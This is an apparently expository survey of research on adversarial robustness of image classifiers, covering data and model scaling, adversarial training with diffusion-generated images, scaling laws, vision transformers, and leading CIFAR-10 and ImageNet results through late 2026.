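*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that ordinary pre-training makes networks more robust as the amount of data grows. The researchers tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, using six kinds of altered picture: random changes of colour and brightness, two types of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from COCO, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies once they are altered. For datasets without matching originals, they estimated this rate from the drop in accuracy relative to a similar set of ordinary images.

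Averaged over the six kinds, the success rate fell with the number of training images:

success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

A thousand times as many images would therefore lower it by about 9.5 points. But larger datasets usually go with larger networks, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they obtained

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

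In this fit, a thousandfold increase in data corresponds to an improvement of only 1.4 points, while a tenfold increase in network size corresponds to 12.5. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images, far fewer than many of the models it beat were trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than its quantity.

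These results are much weaker evidence about adversarial robustness than AutoAttack results. Random colour changes and fixed masks are not chosen to fool a particular network, so the study measures typical performance on difficult pictures and provides little evidence about the worst case. The alterations also have no common size limit, so the results cannot be compared with robust accuracy at 4/255. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that they used no gradient-based attacks.

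Measured robustness can vary widely with the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested a ViT-B trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 78.0% on clean images and 74.4% under SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Accuracy fell to 8.6% under the strongest of three PGD settings and to 0% under CW. Both PGD and CW are gradient-based attacks.

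### The best ImageNet results in late 2026

AdvXL's ViT-g reaches 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, which still appears to be the highest published result. This very large network was adversarially pre-trained on 1.3 billion captioned images, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet with heavy augmentation and, in the last stage, larger images. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is also above the 82.6% that *VanillaBench* reports for the median ordinary classifier, a level that none of the 30 robust models in that comparison reached.

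MeanSparse Swin-L, not AdvXL, leads the RobustBench ImageNet ranking, with 62.1% robust accuracy. Only one of the 30 models listed there uses extra training data, so the ranking mainly shows what training on ImageNet alone can achieve. The operation that MeanSparse adds to a trained network may make it look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench reports that a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% under standard AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation. The unmodified network had 73.71%, so the apparent gain disappeared. If the gain also disappears on ImageNet, the best result without extra data is close to the 59.6% of the original Swin-L, which was trained for 300 epochs with a three-step attack, heavy augmentation and no pre-training.

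Even the strongest of these networks do not categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers, including Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time on the pictures where it disagreed with another, but the average had to be near 50% because each choice could match only one of the two classifiers. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. AdvXL's networks were not tested, so it is unknown whether web-scale training narrows this gap.

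## Training on generated images

Generative models can produce new images that resemble the training set, whereas cropping, mixing and recolouring produce images close to the originals. Adversarial training can use the generated images as extra examples. They also make long training schedules possible, and the two together have raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 60%, reached with CutMix and weight averaging, to about 75%.

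### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, even in a simple statistical model of data. This holds for any training algorithm or type of network, because the smaller set of examples doesn't contain enough information to learn a robust classifier. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

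*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) later gave a construction that makes the reason easy to see. Each example has d features. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns each combination a label of +1 or −1. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

An ordinary classifier can be right every time by using only the sign of the last feature. But an attacker can erase that feature with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier must have learned the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, the training examples give no information about combinations they do not include. For n training examples, Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, d is 23, and there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and the classifier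 can do no better than chance on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

The labels of photographs are not arbitrary, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Prach and Lampert also found in experiments that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on CIFAR-10. They used networks with a built-in guarantee against ℓ2 perturbations instead of adversarial training, so their result is only indirect evidence.

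*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to add outside photographs to adversarial training. The photographs had no labels, so an ordinary classifier assigned them pseudo-labels. Later studies commonly used 500,000 such images with CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues still saw robust overfitting with these added images, but Rebuffi and colleagues did not.

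### From outside photographs to generated ones

Suitable outside photographs are not always available, so Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used images from generative models trained only on the original training set. They trained their best CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-70-16, for 2,000 epochs with 100 million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. It reached 66.1% robust accuracy, nine points above the previous best without outside data and about the same as a network of that size had reached with 500,000 extra real images.

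A generator trained on only 50,000 photographs can fill gaps between them, where the classifier could otherwise behave erratically, but it cannot add information about cats or cars that the photographs lack. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, improved robustness, so part of the benefit may come simply from training the network to be stable at more points.

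Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Researchers usually judge such models by their FID (Fréchet inception distance), which measures how far the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, EDM scored 1.82, compared with 3.28 for DDPM.

1. Ask EDM for 500,000 images of each CIFAR-10 class, five million in all.
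2. Score them with an ordinary classifier and keep the fifth of each class that it recognises most confidently, which leaves one million. For larger sets, skip this selection.
3. Fill 30% of each training batch with original images and 70% with generated ones. For sets larger than one million, use 20% and 80%.
4. Train with TRADES, a ten-step attack, label smoothing and weight averaging.

An epoch still means 50,000 images, whatever the size of the generated set, so it takes the same amount of compute as in ordinary CIFAR-10 training. The table compares the results with those from DDPM images.

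| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

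A WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with one million EDM images reached the same robust accuracy as one trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images. At 2,000 epochs, switching to EDM images raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-70-16 by 4.6 points, even with half as many generated images.

Image quality explains some of this gain, but probably not all of it. When Wang and colleagues improved only the sampling procedure of an older diffusion model, FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98, but robust accuracy rose by just 0.9 points. Using EDM to generate images for a given class, rather than labelling them afterwards, also raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. The DDPM images had been labelled afterwards, so the comparison in the table combines the effects of better images and more reliable labels.

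The selection step may also help by removing most of the hard images, since it keeps only those recognised confidently. Lee and colleagues had found that the hardest CIFAR-10 photographs harm adversarial training. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare selected with unselected images, and their best models used sets without selection.

The generator's training data strongly affects the classifier's robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, a classifier trained with a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet reached a robust accuracy of 23.4%, against 21.6% without generated images. With images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, the figure was 31.3%. That EDM was trained on many more photographs, so most of the larger gain comes from the extra data.

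### Overfitting and schedule length

Generated images change how long it is worth training. With the WRN-28-10 and a fixed schedule of 400 epochs, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the generated set:

| Generated images | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
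| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images. Increasing the set from one million to 50 million images added only 1.2 points, but a 400-epoch run draws at most 16 million generated images, so most of the largest set must have gone unused.

With 20 million generated images, longer schedules raised robust accuracy at the best epoch from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 65.7% after 800, 67.1% after 1,600 and 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. This is the clearest evidence that long adversarial training is harmful on CIFAR-10 because the network trains on the same pictures too often. Even in the 2,000-epoch run of the WRN-70-16, the network trains on each generated image only 1.6 times on average, though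 it trains on each original photograph 400 times.

These schedules take a lot of compute. With a ten-step attack, 2,000 epochs require 22,000 passes per image in the original training set, five times as many as Rebuffi and colleagues used in their CutMix experiments. By the timings Wang and colleagues report, training the WRN-70-16 took two weeks on eight A100 GPUs. Generating the images takes far less compute. EDM produces five million in about 11 hours on four A100s.

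### CutMix with generated images

Once the training set includes a million generated images, stronger augmentation no longer helps a WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues compared six kinds:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with mirroring | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
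| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

The standard deviation over five runs of the first setting was 0.12 points, so the half-point loss from CutMix is probably real, while the differences for Cutout and IDBH could be due to chance. IDBH had added more than two points without generated images. That gain probably disappeared because these augmentations mainly reduced robust overfitting, which the generated images had already removed.

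The result may not hold for larger networks. With real extra images, CutMix had harmed a WRN-28-10 but helped a WRN-70-16, and Wang and colleagues tested only the smaller network. They also averaged weights over only about two epochs, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues had found that CutMix works best with a longer window. Gowal and colleagues had reported that CutMix can be combined with generated images, so the result may depend on details such as network size and the averaging window. CutMix's effect is small compared with the gain from the generated images.

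### Scaling laws for model size, data and compute

Wang and colleagues chose their network and number of images largely by convention. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out which combination gives the most robustness for a given amount of computation. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They almost always showed each image only once. They used seven versions of the data, from different generators and settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

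They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third remains however large the network and dataset become, but it is smaller for better images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, ε and the exponents to the experiments (ε here is not the perturbation budget). The formula predicted results for two versions of the data that they had not used in the fitting, though it worked poorly for the version with the worst images.

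Computation grows with both N and D. For these networks and a ten-step attack, training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. (The usual figure for language models is 6 · N · D. Convolutions apply each weight at many positions in the image, and the attack multiplies the work again.) With computation fixed, a larger network must train on fewer images. The loss is lowest where a 1% increase in either one would reduce it equally:

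αA / N^α = βB′ / D^β, where B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ

The best N therefore grows as computation to the power β/(α + β), and the best D as computation to the power α/(α + β). With good images, the fitted powers are 0.48 and 0.52, so ten times as much computation should go into a network about three times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives powers of 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the computation should go into a larger network, because additional bad images help little.

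By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data. It has 267 million weights, was trained on 100 million images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights. According to the formula for computation, this allowed training on about 340 million images. The smaller network reached 71.59% and needs less than a third of the computation to classify a picture. It was probably also trained on slightly better images, so its lead may not be due to the allocation alone. But when Bartoldson and colleagues compared several networks trained with the same amount of computation, robust accuracy fell as the networks became larger, as predicted.

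People who use a classifier heavily may prefer a network even smaller than the optimum, because it takes less computation to run. According to the formula, making up for halving the network takes only about 10% more training computation, spent on additional images.

Their best network, a WRN-94-16, trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them different, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was three points higher than that of the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, but its training took more than 10²¹ operations, at least five times the 2 × 10²⁰ or so that the formula gives for the WRN-70-16. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%, so the original photographs help but are not essential once a generator has learned from them.

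### The predicted ceiling of 90%

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

They suspected that some attacked images no longer show what their labels say, so three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these classifications and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 images invalid. In some, the attack had made the object unrecognisable, and in others it had made the object look like one from another class. Without the invalid images, the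 network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy 96.5%.

A perturbation of 8/255 is enough to change what some 32×32 pictures appear to show, so 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. The figure of 90% is much less certain. The formula extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude of computation from experiments with one family of networks and one training method. The human estimate comes from three people who worked on the study, and it concerns images designed to fool one network. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, and attacking another network would produce a different set of images. The agreement between the two estimates could therefore be partly a coincidence.

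### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

The scaling laws describe Wide ResNets, which had led on CIFAR-10 for years. Transformers trained from random weights had done badly on that dataset. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViTs with 2×2 patches, without any pre-training, on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*).

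| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After the same number of epochs, the smaller ViT beat the WRN-70-16 with less than a third of the weights and little more than half the computation per image. The longest ViT-L/2 run used 500 million images, counting repeats, as many as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. It scored 1.3 points higher, even though it had fewer distinct images and they were of lower quality. Transformers therefore seem to have an advantage at this scale, although Wu and colleagues also used different settings for TRADES and label smoothing.

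The generated images contributed much of the improvement. In 1,000-epoch runs, Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch and tested the ViT-B/2 with a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with original images only, 71.3% with half of each, 73.8% with 90% generated and 73.6% with generated images only. They also replaced SGD, the usual optimiser for Wide ResNets, with Lion. The ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of only 75.1% with SGD, compared with 94.4% with Lion. Lion raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by just 0.1 points, so the new optimiser made the transformer trainable but does not explain its lead.

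### Aligning the classifier with diffusion features

The recipes so far discard everything in the diffusion model except its pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use the features it computes while removing noise. These features vary more between images than those of an adversarially trained classifier, and they are slightly robust already. The method, diffusion representation alignment, adds three operations to each training step:

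1. Add a little noise to the unattacked image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record its features from a middle layer.
2. Pass the attacked image through the classifier, then convert the classifier's features to the same form with a small extra network.
3. Add a penalty to the usual loss that is lower the more closely the two sets of features point in the same direction.

The total loss is L_AT − 1.2 · cos(g(h_attacked), h_diffusion), where L_AT is the usual adversarial loss, h stands for the features and g for the extra network. The classifier doesn't use the diffusion model or g at test time, so it is as fast as before. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

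| Network | Generated images | Clean, usual | Clean, aligned | AutoAttack, usual | AutoAttack, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Alignment helped most when training used no generated images and the diffusion model was the only source of additional training signal. When training included millions of images generated by the same model, alignment still added 0.5 to 1 point.

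One control experiment suggests that the diffusion model's features are useful because the model learned to generate images. Huang and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images, then aligned the WRN-28-10 with that network instead. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the result without alignment. They also retested Yagoda and colleagues' method, which relies on frozen diffusion features, using an attack that averages over the random noise. The method's robust accuracy dropped substantially, which supports the earlier doubts about it.

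Huang and colleagues generated four million images for ImageNet, about three times as many as the dataset contains. They initialized their networks with DINOv3 weights, which come from large-scale pre-training without labels, and trained them at ε = 4/255.

| Training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, AutoAttack | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
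| With alignment | 74.53% | 51.77% | 76.23% | 52.95% |
| With generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Generated images also help on ImageNet, where they raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B. But the baselines were low, and the best result is about level with the 56.1% that Singh and colleagues had reached without generated images, using a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem. It is unclear how much generated images would add to that stronger recipe. The best result is also far below the 71.0% from adversarial pre-training on web images, though that used a much larger network.

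### A noise-and-filter preprocessor

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, combined adversarial training on EDM images with a preprocessor that alters each image before it reaches the network. During both training and testing, the preprocessor adds random noise to every pixel value and then smooths the image many times with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so preserves edges. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0–255 scale, nearly six times the attacker's budget.

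Random noise makes robust accuracy difficult to measure. An attacker who computes a perturbation for one draw of the noise faces a different draw when the network classifies the image, so the attack may fail by bad luck. Standard AutoAttack is reliable for networks that always treat an image in the same way. For random ones, evaluators use expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several draws at each step. Stalder and colleagues report both:

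| Network | Generated images | AutoAttack, no preprocessor | AutoAttack, preprocessor | AutoAttack with EoT, preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 1 million | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 50 million | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Under EoT, the apparent gain shrank by more than half for the smallest network and by almost half for the largest. The baselines for the WRN-28-10 are also weak, because Stalder and colleagues could not reproduce the published results. They do not know why. Wang and colleagues had reached 67.31% with the same network and 20 million images, and against that result the gain under EoT would be 3.6 points instead of 6.5. The WRN-82-12 without the preprocessor is a published network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 150 million generated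 images.

The filter may also distort the gradient that attacks follow, a problem called gradient masking. To get around this, Stalder and colleagues designed an attack that uses the filtered image without noise to approximate the preprocessor's average output. On the WRN-28 networks, the preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points at the usual budget under every attack they tried, including this one. At larger budgets, its unusually large lead disappeared under this attack, and they suspect that gradient masking had caused that lead.

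This test is useful but not conclusive. The filter is not linear, so filtering an image without noise does not give the average of the noisy results. The special attack took only ten steps, and its result was not reported for the WRN-82-12. A stronger adaptive attack could lower the 73.00% figure further.

### The best CIFAR-10 results in late 2026

Excluding results with doubtful evaluations, the highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 appears to be 74.97%, from the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 95.76%. (One table in their paper gives the robust accuracy as 74.94%.) The preprocessor's 74.32% was already lower, and EoT reduced it to 73.00%. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench also does not accept defences that use randomness at test time. RobustBench lists 75.28% for a network modified with MeanSparse, but an adapted attack reduced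 that figure.

Nobody seems to have combined the separate improvements yet. The ViT-L/2 was trained on the older EDM images, without feature alignment. Wu and colleagues expect that its robust accuracy would rise further with the better and more varied images of Bartoldson and colleagues, which were not public when Wu and colleagues ran their experiments.
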